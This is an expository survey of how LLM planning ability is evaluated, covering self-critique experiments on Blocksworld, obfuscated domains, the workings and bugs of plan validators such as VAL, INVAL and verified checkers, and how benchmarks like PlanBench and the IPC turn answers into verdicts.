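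Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested self-criticism on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to check it. If the checker found a fault, GPT-4 tried again using the criticism, for up to 15 rounds. VAL then judged the final plans. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt and 55 with self-criticism. When VAL replaced GPT-4 as the checker, GPT-4 solved 88.

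GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. About 41% of the plans it accepted were therefore invalid.

The acceptance rate of 84% for invalid plans overstates how lenient GPT-4 was towards any one plan, though. The process stopped as soon as it accepted something. Invalid plans that it rejected went back for revision and mostly dropped out of the count, while those it wrongly accepted stayed in. In a separate count of GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans, Stechly and colleagues found that it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans, or 18.6%, and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones, or 15.5%. (They also report an overall accuracy of 71.8%, which does not fit these counts. The counts imply 82.4%.)

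Even at the lower rate, a checker that rejects most invalid plans will probably approve one over a long series of attempts. Suppose GPT-4 never finds a valid plan for some problem, and each invalid plan has an independent 18.6% chance of approval. The chance that it approves at least one within 15 rounds is then about 95%, so it would accept an invalid plan for nearly every such problem.

Self-criticism raised GPT-4's success rate from 40% to 55%. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain, because GPT-4 reached only 42% when Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead. Self-criticism still helped much less than a validator did.

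*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results with models from October 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it criticised its own plans and took a majority vote over five criticisms. With VAL as the checker, it reached 91.5%, so in this case self-criticism worked almost as well as the validator.

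Most of the difference in results came from the prompt for the criticism. Bohnet and colleagues tested different versions of this prompt on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, using one criticism per plan and up to ten revisions.

| What the prompt for the criticism contained | First plan valid | Final plan valid |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's rules, and instructions to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write out the next state | 55.7% | 79.5% |
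| The same instructions without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 56.1% | 57.5% |

A general request to check the plan achieved almost nothing. The most detailed prompt has the model check the plan as a validator does, writing out the state after each step. After the first step of plan C, the model has to record that the hand is holding yellow, which it can easily miss if it reads the plan as a whole. The 2023 experiment included the domain's rules but didn't specify the form of the criticism, which may explain part of its poor result. It's hard to say how much, because the models and the planning prompts also differed.

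Accepting invalid plans was still by far the most common error, and rejecting valid ones was rare. The gap between Gemini and a validator also widened on larger problems. With three to seven blocks, Gemini reached 79.5% without voting and 92.7% when VAL checked the plans. Self-criticism also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller problems, but it did not help the much smaller Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld.

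More general methods of self-correction have done less well. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks in plain English and checked every action against a PDDL description that the models could not see. The methods they tested included having the model revise its own drafts, keep notes on its mistakes, and use a separate critic. No method for writing a whole plan was significantly better than a direct request after correction for multiple comparisons. For agents that acted step by step, neither the notes nor the critic helped. Only 40 of the tasks were solvable, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The models recognised the other ten as unsolvable in fewer than 10% of attempts.

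### Taking away the familiar words

In ordinary Blocksworld, a model could write a valid plan by applying the rules in the prompt, or by relying on what it already knows about blocks and hands. An obfuscated problem is meant to separate the two. It keeps the structure of the original but replaces the names of its actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. In the misleading version from *PlanBench*, picking up becomes "attack", putting down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". With red, blue, orange and yellow as objects a, b, c and d, plan C looks like this:

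| Plan C | Plan C in the obfuscated problem |
|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object d from object c |
| Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome object c from object a |

The second step is impossible because attacking requires harmony, which feasting has just removed. Nobody has expectations about feasting and harmony, so the right-hand column is neither plausible nor implausible, and a reader can find the fault only by looking up the rules.

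For a planner, the original and renamed versions are the same problem. Each old name corresponds to exactly one new name, so an action is applicable in a state exactly when its renamed version is applicable in the renamed state. A plan is therefore valid exactly when its renamed version is, and any difference in a model's success rate must come from the names. GPT-4's success rate fell from 34.3% to 4.3% when misleading words replaced the original names, so Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its earlier successes were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning.

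The names also affected GPT-4's judgement of plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues found that it accepted invalid plans and rejected valid ones at similar rates. In the obfuscated version, it accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. Its overall accuracy there was 79.6%, while rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. Stechly and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often made false assumptions about which preconditions held.

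Katz and colleagues object to using obfuscated problems to measure planning ability. Planning researchers created these problems to test programs for which names carry no meaning, but language models learn from text in which "attack" and "harmony" do have meanings. Uninformative or misleading names could make the instructions ambiguous and make a model perform worse for reasons unrelated to planning. Katz and colleagues conclude that such domains may not test language models reliably, and they recommend new domains and newly generated problems instead.

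There is evidence that names alone affect planning performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld while leaving the possible states, actions and shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every fact renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more inapplicable actions and more malformed ones. A malformed action may be only a slip in writing down an unfamiliar term, which supports the objection. Inapplicable actions are harder to interpret, because the same decline could occur if the model misread the rules or if it had been relying on familiar words all along.

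Misleading meanings can't be the whole problem, since GPT-4 did no better when random strings replaced the misleading words. But random strings can also cause errors, because they are hard to tell apart and easy to miscopy.

The objection therefore weakens conclusions from failure much more than conclusions from success. Solving obfuscated problems shows that a model doesn't need the familiar words, but failing could mean either that it can't plan or only that the unfamiliar names confuse it. Asking about single actions would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model can correctly state what "attack object c" requires and changes, but still writes plans in which that step is impossible, confusion over the names is a less likely explanation.

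## How a plan validator works and where it can err

Obfuscation doesn't affect a validator, because it only matches names against the domain file. Its method is the definition of validity written as a loop, in which any report ends the run:

```
validate(domain, problem, plan):
    parse all three; if one is unreadable, report a syntax error
    for each step of the plan:
        if the domain has no action of that name, report an unknown action
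        if the objects are wrong in number or type, report a type error
    state := initial facts of the problem
    for i := 1 to length of plan:
        a := step i, with its objects in place of the variables
        missing := facts in pre(a) that are not in state
        if missing is not empty, report "step i inapplicable" and missing
        state := (state \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
    unmet := facts in the goal that are not in state
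    if unmet is not empty, report "goal not reached" and unmet
    report "valid"
```

PDDL also allows preconditions with "not" and "or". For these, a validator evaluates a logical formula instead of looking for missing facts.

Plans C and D fail at different points and produce different reports. The table also includes two misworded versions of plan B.

| Plan | Where the run ends | Report |
|---|---|---|
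| Plan B | After the goal test | Valid |
| Plan C | Step 2, pick up orange | Inapplicable: the hand is not empty |
| Plan D | Goal test | Goal not reached: orange is not on red |
| Plan B with "lift orange" as step 3 | Check of names | Unknown action: lift |
| Plan B with "stack orange" as step 4 | Check of objects | Type error: stack needs two blocks |

The last two faults are in the wording, so whether they occur depends partly on how a benchmark translates a model's text into PDDL.

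Small details of the loop can change a verdict. Suppose a plan has a truck drive from Paris to Paris. The action both deletes and adds the fact that the truck is in Paris. In the definition by Abdulaziz and Lammich, deletions come before additions, so the truck stays in Paris. A validator that used the opposite order would leave the truck with no location and reject later steps that need it to be in Paris.

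Plans are harder to check in hierarchical planning, where a plan must also result from breaking a given task into smaller tasks in permitted ways. Katz and colleagues note that validating such a plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

### VAL and its repair advice

VAL dates from the third International Planning Competition in 2002. The entrants' planners produced more than 5,000 plans (Howey and Long, 2003, *Validating plans with continuous effects*), so the organisers needed an automatic way to check them. An earlier validator by Drew McDermott accepted only plans whose actions came one after another, but the 2002 competition included actions that could overlap in time. Entrants could download VAL from the competition's website and use it to find mistakes in their planners before the organisers did.

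By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed setting names the failed actions, but Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, found that this was often not enough. For example, an action that starts a large factory machine might have a long, complicated precondition and fail only because the machine is not switched on. They therefore added repair advice, which lists the changes to the state that would make a failed condition true. If the condition joins several parts with "and", the advice covers every false part. If it joins them with "or", the advice lists the options, any one of which is enough. For a numerical condition, the advice includes the current values.

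For plan C, the advice would be to make the hand empty before step 2. Three actions could do that at this point: putting yellow on the table, stacking it on red, or stacking it back on orange. Only the first lets the rest of the plan work, because the other two cover a block that must be clear later. VAL's advice includes the missing condition, but not which action to add or what else that action might disrupt.

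Howey and colleagues point out that finding a repair can be as hard as planning. They automated only the clear cases, where the plan already contains an action that achieves the missing condition or where only one possible action could achieve it. In other cases, a person chooses the repair. They developed the advice for human planners, including those working on the Mars lander Beagle 2. Researchers now give similar reports to language models.

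### Actions that take time

In PDDL2.1, the version of the language used in 2002, an action with a duration can have conditions and effects at its start and end, and conditions that must hold throughout. VAL splits such an action into two instantaneous actions, its start and its end. If another action takes place in between, VAL checks that the conditions that must hold throughout are still true afterwards. The plan then becomes a sequence of instantaneous steps that a loop like the one above can process. Two of these steps may happen at the same moment only if neither changes a fact that the other needs and neither adds a fact that the other deletes.

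This is not enough when quantities change continuously. Howey and Long give the example of a generator that must run for 100 time units and burns one unit of fuel per time unit. It holds 60 units and starts full. Two reserve tanks hold 25 units each, and fuel flows out of them quickly at first, then more slowly. The generator must never overflow while a tank is emptying into it.

Suppose the first tank is opened five time units after the generator starts, when the generator holds 55 units. After another *t* time units it holds

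*V*(*t*) = 55 + *t* − 0.04*t*².

The tank is empty at *t* = 25. The generator holds 55 units at both the start and the end of refuelling, but in between the level peaks at 61.25 and is above 60 from about *t* = 6.91 to *t* = 18.09. Checking only the start and end would miss this, so VAL has to work out when the curve crosses 60. If refuelling starts 6.25 time units after the generator does, rather than 5, the peak is exactly 60 and the condition holds.

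Finding such crossings is easy for a quadratic curve but can be very hard for other functions. According to *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003), early VAL could guarantee a verdict only if all continuous effects were linear, or if they were all polynomial and no condition that must hold throughout involved a polynomial of degree above two. By 2004 VAL also handled some exponential functions, which Howey and colleagues needed to model Beagle 2's battery.

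A newer tool, PPS, advances time in fixed steps instead. Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026) built it for PDDL+, an extension of PDDL with processes and events that happen whether or not the plan includes them. The user chooses the step length, which is 1 by default. PPS simulates the plan together with these processes and events, and checks preconditions and the goal as usual.

With this approach, the step length can affect the verdict. Suppose a simulator advances in steps of 0.25 time units and treats every rate as constant within a step. For the refuelling that peaks at exactly 60, it would calculate a peak of 60.125 and report an overflow. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computation.

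If an action is inapplicable, PPS stops and reports the time, the unmet goals and an estimate of the distance to the goal. In a railway example from Scala and colleagues, an action for one train is inapplicable at time 290. The unmet goals include a different train coming to a stop, and the estimated distance is 23,734. These figures describe the state in which the simulation stopped. They don't measure how wrong the plan is, since later steps might have achieved some of those goals once someone repaired the fault.

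### When PDDL allows two verdicts

Howey and colleagues also built VAL to help people check their understanding of PDDL2.1. The language has a formal definition, but they observe that such definitions are "read in detail by few and understood in all details by even fewer". With a validator, anyone can write a small domain and a plan and see whether the plan passes. A validator is useful even for planners that have been proved sound, because the proof relies on how the people who wrote it interpreted the language.

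If everyone uses the same validator, its mistakes can become part of the working definition of a valid plan. Patrik Haslum wrote *INVAL*, the Independent PDDL plan Validator, as a second check. Its code is meant to follow the published definitions as simply as possible, even if that makes it slower, and it doesn't handle actions with durations. If VAL and INVAL give different results for a plan, either one of them has a bug or PDDL is ambiguous. *ArriVAL* (Asai, 2021) is another validator for classical plans, with only 941 lines of code.

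PDDL doesn't clearly define what it means for two actions in a domain to have the same name. In the bug tracker of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, the contributor florian (2014) described such a domain in *generate error for duplicate actions in PDDL*. Neither validator could verify Fast Downward's plans for it. VAL seemed to consider only the first of the two actions, while INVAL rejected the whole domain.

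Types can also be ambiguous. PDDL's grammar allows a domain to place the type "amphibious vehicle" under "either car or boat". This could mean that every amphibious vehicle is both a car and a boat, or that each is one or the other. If an action needs a car, an amphibious vehicle qualifies under the first reading but may not under the second. Abdulaziz and Lammich left this feature out of their validator because existing validators seemed to interpret it differently.

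For actions with durations, the disagreement can be about how short the gap between two events may be. In another of Howey and Long's plans for the generator, the first refuelling ends at time 51 and the second starts at 51.01. The two events can't coincide because the second refuelling may start only when no other is under way. Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2026), in *Over All, PDDL Semantics is Simultaneously Simple and Hard to Get Right*, distinguish two rules. Under one, any gap greater than zero is enough, so the plan is valid. Under the other, the gap must be at least some fixed length ε, so the plan is invalid if ε is, say, 0.1. VAL uses the second rule and lets the user set ε, so it will reject plans that are valid under the first rule if the user sets ε too high.

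A related case involves events that have to coincide. Suppose two people lift a table, and each can hold up one end only while the other end is also up. Neither can start first, but the PDDL2.1 definition allows them to start at exactly the same moment. Gigante and colleagues tried seven planners on problems like this, and each planner failed on at least one, either wrongly reporting that there was no solution or not finishing. A validator that follows the definition would accept plans that these planners can't find. Some researchers consider it a flaw that PDDL2.1 allows such plans, since exact simultaneity is physically impossible, but Gigante and colleagues take no side.

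These ambiguities don't affect ordinary Blocksworld, which has no durations, "either" types or duplicate names. They matter more for benchmarks with elaborate domains and for domains that a language model has written.

### A validator with a machine-checked proof

Because two validators can agree and both be wrong, Abdulaziz and Lammich built one and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. They started from their formal definition of a valid plan, which is about 50 lines long. They count 163 lines for the corresponding part of INVAL and 224 for VAL, although the comparison is rough because the tools support different features.

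A short definition is easier for people to check, but a computer can't run it directly because it uses abstract notions such as "there is a final state in which the goal holds". Abdulaziz and Lammich replaced these with algorithms and efficient data structures, and proved that the results stayed the same. Isabelle then generated the program from the final version. Their main theorem is that the checker accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid, which rules out both false acceptances and false rejections.

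One study compared a verified validator with VAL and INVAL on plans that Fast Downward had produced for 27 domains from past competitions. INVAL accepted 1,374 plans, the verified validator 1,373 and VAL 1,263.

VAL's shortfall of 111 plans came entirely from crashes in seven of the domains. In the Parking domain, for example, it crashed on 20 of 100 plans. A crash gives no verdict on the plan, but a benchmark that counted every result other than "valid" as a failure would wrongly reject it. The one plan that only the verified validator rejected belonged to a problem file with an empty list of objects, which the official grammar doesn't allow.

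The verified validator was much faster than INVAL and usually about as fast as VAL. Its slowest check took five seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for VAL's slowest and 51 seconds for INVAL's.

Outside the competition problems, Abdulaziz and Lammich found a more serious bug in VAL. Suppose a domain has a relation P and objects named O, OA, OB and AOB. If an action requires the fact (P OA OB) and the state contains only (P O AOB), VAL treats the precondition as true. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepts.

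The object names in both facts spell OAOB when run together, so VAL may have been comparing names without a separator. If so, the bug would affect only unusual sets of names. With blocks called a, ab, b and bb, VAL could treat "ab is on b" and "a is on bb" as the same fact. Names such as red, blue, orange and yellow would be safe because none begins with another, and numbered names such as b1 to b20 would be safe because the letter b marks where each one starts. The bug has therefore probably had little effect on published Blocksworld results.

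They found two other bugs. VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan that contains an action with no preconditions, such as the "try to pick up" action described earlier. INVAL can run forever if its type checker is on and a domain's types are defined in a circle.

The competition plans revealed none of these three bugs. They came from a planner designed to return only valid plans, so they mainly tested whether the validators accept valid plans. Language models produce many invalid plans, so when researchers evaluate them, the greater concern is that a validator will accept an invalid one. The comparison provides little evidence of how often that happens.

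Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to the tools' developers, but it is unclear whether all of them have been fixed. Even when developers fix a bug, researchers may keep using an old copy. After florian reported a bug in 2014, Derek Long, who helped write VAL, sent a corrected version, 4.2.10. In 2016 florian could find no record that anyone had updated the copy of VAL distributed with Fast Downward. Researchers can test their own copy for the naming bug with a small problem that uses the four object names above.

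The verified validator's proof doesn't cover the parser, which reads the PDDL files, or the command-line interface, which passes them to the checker and displays the result. If the parser read "a is on b" as "b is on a", the checker would judge the plan against the wrong problem. People also have to read the 50-line definition to judge whether it captures what PDDL is supposed to mean. To reduce the risk of a mistake in the definition, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that it has some properties a sensible definition should have. For example, carrying out a well-typed plan never produces a fact about an undeclared object.

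The validator supports most competition problems, but not conditional effects or actions with durations. *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, by Abdulaziz and Lammich, contains the definitions and proofs, along with a second verified checker for the language that Fast Downward uses internally.

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the approach to actions with durations. Their validator sorts the start and end times in a plan, applies the effects at each time, and checks between each pair of neighbouring times that the conditions required throughout an action hold. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, so it needs no minimum gap ε. They also proved that their definition of a valid plan is equivalent to a more complicated one that closely follows the original definition of PDDL2.1.

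The new validator and VAL gave the same result on every plan tested, which came from two planners and covered 11 competition domains. The new validator was slower but never took more than a second. Its parser, again, has not been proved correct, and the validator doesn't handle continuous change, so it couldn't check the generator example.

### Validators written for one benchmark

Some benchmarks can't use an existing validator. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) generated 2,296 small workflow problems in which a system must ask the user for missing information and call services that depend on one another. VAL did not support some PDDL features in these problems, so Kang used a planner to check the language models' answers.

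To test whether a model's plan was executable, Kang removed the original goals and required the planner to include the plan's actions. To test whether it was valid, Kang required both the actions and the goals. If the shortest plan that met these requirements was longer than the model's plan, the model's plan was missing actions and was invalid.

Plan C, for example, fails because the shortest plan that includes its three actions and reaches the goal is plan B, which has four. Plan D also fails, because any plan that includes its four actions and reaches the goal needs at least six. The requirements must also fix the order of the actions. Otherwise, the four steps of plan B would pass in any order.

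This is a reasonable solution when no validator supports the domain, but it makes the verdicts harder to check. Abdulaziz and Koller argue that validators make plans more trustworthy mainly because a validator should be much simpler than a planner, and so easier to inspect. Kang's verdicts depend on a planner and on the code that translates each answer into requirements, and a bug in either could change the result.

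Debnath and colleagues wrote their own plan checker for their experiments on renamed facts. It applies the usual tests of wording, preconditions and the goal. For renamed domains, it also rejects any action whose name isn't in the version shown to the model, then translates the accepted names back to the originals before running the plan. Without that check, a model could ignore the renaming and get credit for using the familiar names.

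Katz and colleagues warn that validation code written for one task and mixed in with the rest of the program may not check that every action in an answer is one of the allowed actions. They report seeing this problem in some research on planning with language models. In Blocksworld, for instance, a programmer might represent the blocks as lists and write a function that moves a block from one list to another. The function would carry out "move orange onto red" even though the domain has no such action and the hand might be full. Katz and colleagues recommend a separate validator, and advise anyone who introduces a new domain to supply a sound one.

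A custom validator needs its own tests. Debnath and colleagues ran a related check on the lists of possible actions they used to estimate problem difficulty. They rebuilt the lists independently for seven domains and replayed 1,006 saved optimal plans with them, and every plan reached the goal. A test like this can show that a program is too strict, but not that it is too lenient, since a program that accepted everything would also pass.

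Testing whether a validator is too lenient requires plans known to be invalid, which are easy to make from optimal plans. Removing any action from a plan with the fewest possible actions makes the plan invalid, because otherwise a shorter valid plan would exist. Plan B provides four such tests, including plan C.

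## How planning benchmarks turn a model's answer into a verdict

Validators such as VAL read PDDL, but a language model in a planning benchmark usually reads and writes English. The benchmark therefore has to translate the problem into English, find the plan in the model's answer, and translate that plan into PDDL. Mistakes in these steps can change the verdict even if the validator works correctly.

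### One PlanBench problem from start to finish

*PlanBench* starts from a PDDL domain, for which a generator produces random problems. In the notation used earlier, the problem behind plans A to D looks like this:

```
(define (problem four-blocks)
 (:domain blocksworld)
 (:objects a b c d)
 (:init (on a b) (on d c) (on-table b) (on-table c)
        (clear a) (clear d) (arm-empty))
 (:goal (on c a)))
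```

The letters a to d stand for red, blue, orange and yellow. The planner Fast Downward solves the problem, and its solution is the reference plan, plan B.

Next, a program translates the problem into English. It has a template for each kind of fact, so `(on a b)` becomes "the red block is on top of the blue block", and it joins the results. The prompt contains the rules of the domain, one solved example and then the new problem. In the example, the blue block is on the orange block and the goal is the reverse. The plan is to unstack blue from orange, put down blue, pick up orange and stack orange on blue. Each action has its own line, and a marker shows where the plan ends, so that a program can separate the plan from any commentary.

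GPT-4 replied with the six lines of plan A. A program then turned each line back into PDDL, so the first became `(unstack d c)`. Valmeekam and colleagues say the program can either match each line against the templates or take the verb as the action and the nouns as the objects. VAL ran the six actions and found the plan valid, so the benchmark recorded a success. If the program can't reasonably extract a plan from an answer, the answer counts as incorrect.

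VAL doesn't receive the English prompt, so it can't detect mistakes there. For example, Logistics is a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, and its prompt for finding the plan with the shortest total time contains a mistake. Under the prompt's rules, a flight takes five minutes, and loading or unloading takes one. The solved example has two flights, one loading and one unloading, which makes 12 minutes, but the prompt gives the total as four. That is the number of actions, so a model that follows the example could minimise the number of actions instead of the time.

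The wording also complicates comparisons with obfuscated problems, because the prompts differ in more than their names. The ordinary Blocksworld prompt explains the rules in everyday English, while the obfuscated one lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. But the obfuscated prompt is more explicit, so this difference probably doesn't explain why models do worse on it.

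### The eight tasks in PlanBench

Writing a plan is only one of the eight tasks in *PlanBench*.

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a plan for a new problem | A valid plan |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write the cheapest plan, given the cost of each action | A valid plan with the lowest possible cost |
| Plan verification | Judge a plan and explain any fault | The right verdict and, for an invalid plan, a real fault |
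| Reasoning about execution | Predict the state after an executable series of actions | The state that a program computes |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again after its goal facts have changed order or number | A valid plan |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem for which the beginning of the example plan is enough | A valid plan |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | A valid plan from the changed state |
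| Plan generalization | Continue a repeating pattern from the example plans in a new problem | A valid plan |

In the Blocksworld version of replanning, the change comes while the hand is holding a block. For instance, the change could interrupt plan B after its first step, leaving yellow on top of red and the hand empty. The rest of plan B would then fail, because the hand can't put down a block it isn't holding. A valid new plan would first take yellow off red.

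Valmeekam and colleagues regard only the first two tasks as actual planning and call the others simpler auxiliary tasks. Some of these need no planning. When the goal facts are only reordered, or some are left out, the example's plan is still valid and the model can copy it word for word. High scores on these versions of goal reformulation are therefore weak evidence of planning ability.

### How format and limits affect the verdict

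*PlanBench* expects one action per line. Suppose a model shortens plan B by writing "unstack yellow from orange and put it down" on a single line. A program that reads only one action per line might keep the first action and drop the second. VAL would then receive plan C and correctly reject it, although the model had described a valid plan.

Unexpected words are a harder problem. A strict program would reject "lift orange", although the meaning is clear, while a lenient one might correct the model's planning mistakes. For example, a plan that begins with "pick up yellow" is invalid, because yellow is on orange and the rules allow picking up only from the table. A program that used the current state could replace the line with "unstack yellow from orange", the only way to lift yellow at that point, but the plan's success would then be partly due to the program. A reasonable compromise is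 to accept synonyms and other names for objects when the domain's vocabulary allows only one reading, without ever using the current state or the goal to interpret them.

The program also needs a rule for answers that contain several plans. Models often draft a plan, find a fault and write another. If the program accepted any valid plan in the text, a model could succeed by listing guesses. Checking only the last complete plan, or the one in a designated place, prevents this.

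Length limits can also affect the verdict. The version of GPT-4 that Valmeekam and colleagues used could process about 8,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, including the prompt. That is enough for a list of Blocksworld actions, but a model that writes a long reasoning trace can reach such a limit before it starts the plan. If it reaches the limit partway through the plan, the extracted steps may all be possible, but VAL will report that the goal was not reached, as it does for Plan D for a different reason. A missing end marker suggests that the answer was cut short.

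A time limit can have the same effect. When a model runs on a company's servers, the waiting time depends partly on how busy the servers are, so others can reproduce a token limit more easily. If the connection fails, the fair remedy is to send the question again.

Limits can still be legitimate, since someone who needs a plan within a minute has no use for one that takes an hour. But a low success rate under a tight limit shows only that the model can't solve many of the problems within that limit.

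### Answers without a plan

The success rate in *PlanBench* has two factors:

success rate = share of answers with an extractable plan × share of those plans that are valid.

When a benchmark discards answers without a plan, its score measures only how often the plans a model produces are valid. That score can be much higher than the share of all answers that contain a valid plan, and using it can even reverse a ranking.

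Suppose a benchmark gives each of two models 50 easy and 50 hard problems. The first writes a plan for every easy problem, and 40 are valid. It writes plans for only ten of the hard problems, and two are valid. The second writes a plan for every problem, with 40 valid on the easy ones and ten on the hard ones.

| | Valid plans | Extractable plans | Success rate over all problems | Rate after discarding answers without a plan |
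|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 42 | 60 | 42% | 70% |
| Second model | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

The second model solves as many easy problems as the first and five times as many hard ones, yet it looks worse if the researchers discard missing answers. The first model's 70% comes mostly from easy problems because all its missing answers were for hard ones. Discarding missing answers does little harm only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to the problems, such as a server failure.

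Counting missing answers as failures is therefore the better default, but the success rate then depends on formatting and limits as well as planning. Researchers can separate these effects by also reporting how many answers had no extractable plan, and why.

### Stricter rules for planners

The International Planning Competition (IPC) treats an invalid plan much more harshly than a missing one. The rules for its hierarchical planning track, given in *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track* (2023), required the organisers to verify every plan. If a planner returned one invalid plan, all its problems in that domain counted as unsolved. If that happened in more than one domain, the planner was disqualified. The IPC's 2023 learning track had the same rule.

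| Rule | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|
| *PlanBench* | Failure on that problem | Failure on that problem |
| Missing answers discarded | Failure on that problem | No effect on the score |
| IPC 2023, hierarchical and learning tracks | No points for the whole domain, and disqualification if it happens in more than one | No points for that problem |

*PlanBench* does not penalise wrong guesses, so a model should always answer, whereas a planner in the competition should return a plan only if the plan is certain to be correct.

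The harsh rule makes sense for planners because their designers usually claim that they are sound. A single invalid plan refutes that claim, at least for the program as written, and casts doubt on the planner's other results. Language models come with no such guarantee. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench*, but under the competition's rule its invalid plans would have reduced its score to zero. A system that ran VAL on GPT-4's answers and returned only the valid plans would keep all 206.

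Optimality has no such easy remedy, because checking it can be as hard as planning. In the hierarchical competition's optimal tracks, a valid but non-optimal plan counted as invalid. Under the IPC's *Evaluation schema* for the 2008 optimization tracks, one non-optimal plan meant a score of zero for the whole domain, although the organisers would try to let participants fix the bug and rerun the planner. The organisers intended to detect such plans by finding optimal solutions themselves, mainly with solvers written for particular domains.

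Katz and colleagues consider it meaningless to measure how often a planner's plans happen to be optimal if the planner can't guarantee optimal plans. The cost-optimal task in *PlanBench* measures this. Their objection is convincing if someone wants to rely on the model for a new problem, where nobody knows the optimal cost. But in *PlanBench* a planner has already found the optimal cost, so how often the model found an optimal plan on those problems is well defined.

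Other tracks accept any valid plan and vary the number of points. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, describe the three scores in the classical track, each between 0 and 1 per problem:

- In the optimal track, a planner scores 1 for an optimal plan and 0 otherwise.
- In the satisficing track, it scores *C*\*/*C*, where *C* is the cost of its cheapest plan and *C*\* is the cost of a reference plan.
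- In the agile track, only speed matters. A planner scores 1 for a plan within one second and 1 − log *T*/log 300 for a plan after *T* seconds, up to a limit of 300.

Plan A costs six and plan B costs four, so plan A would score 0 in the optimal track and 4/6, or about 0.67, in the satisficing track. In the agile track, it would score 1 if the planner found it within a second and about 0.5 if the search took 17 seconds. All planners had 8 GiB of memory, and 30 minutes per problem in the optimal and satisficing tracks.

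Planners can also lose points for reasons other than search. In the optimal track, 11 of the 22 competitors had poor or no support for conditional effects, which were needed to solve one of the seven domains, Rubik's Cube. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, remark that the event is also a programming competition. To limit the effect of bugs, the organisers ran several rounds of tests and let participants check whether the scripts had read their planners' results correctly. Researchers who test language models could likewise use a few practice problems to check that their programs can read each model's answers.

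### Other benchmark designs

*PlanBench* requires hand-written English templates for every new domain. AutoPlanBench instead has a language model translate the PDDL. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023), which presents the method, found that models performed about as well with the automatic prompts as with the hand-written ones from *PlanBench*. It also compared four ways of getting actions from a model. In some, the model writes a whole plan, with or without reasoning first, and in others it chooses one action at a time. According to Bohnet and colleagues, AutoPlanBench adds ten domains with 21 problems each, and every problem comes in PDDL and English with an optimal reference plan.

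Automatic translation makes new domains easy to add, but it can introduce errors that a person writing a template probably would not make. Katz and colleagues found that an earlier version of AutoPlanBench translated the action `get-pop`, which means getting a soda, as "get population of an object". A model could still solve the problem by following the stated rules, but the misleading name accidentally obfuscates it slightly. A missing precondition would be worse, because a model could then fail for following the prompt correctly. If the English left out the rule that the hand must be empty, plan C would be a reasonable answer, but VAL would still reject it because the PDDL contains the rule.

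ACPBench avoids most of the extraction problem by asking about single steps, such as whether an action is applicable. Short answers are easy to compare with the correct ones, and a wrong answer shows which part of planning went wrong. But success on separate questions doesn't show that a model can combine the steps into a plan. Small conventions also matter more when the whole answer is one number, as with the off-by-one answers in *ACPBench Hard*.

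Natural Plan, which *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes as a set of realistic planning and scheduling problems, starts from natural language. Katz and colleagues group it with TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, and separate both from benchmarks that translate PDDL into English. VAL cannot check a plan without a PDDL domain, so a benchmark of this kind has to compare answers with stored solutions, check them with code written for its own constraints, or have a person or a model judge them. Comparing answers with a stored solution works well if only one answer is correct, but it can reject a correct schedule if several would do.

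*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade answers. The benchmark, which is unrelated to *PlanBench*, has 467 problems drawn from a collection of more than 30 types of task, including staff rosters, delivery routes and emergency response. Each problem comes with a checklist of requirements, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b checks whether an answer meets each one. The main score, All-pass, counts only answers that meet every requirement. A second score is the average share of requirements met.

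Under all-pass, as under plan validity, a single fault is enough to fail an answer. But all-pass relies on a model to judge each item. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each item, it would fail about 14% of perfect answers to a problem with 15 items. It could also pass a faulty plan by wrongly accepting one item, whereas a sound validator never accepts an invalid plan.

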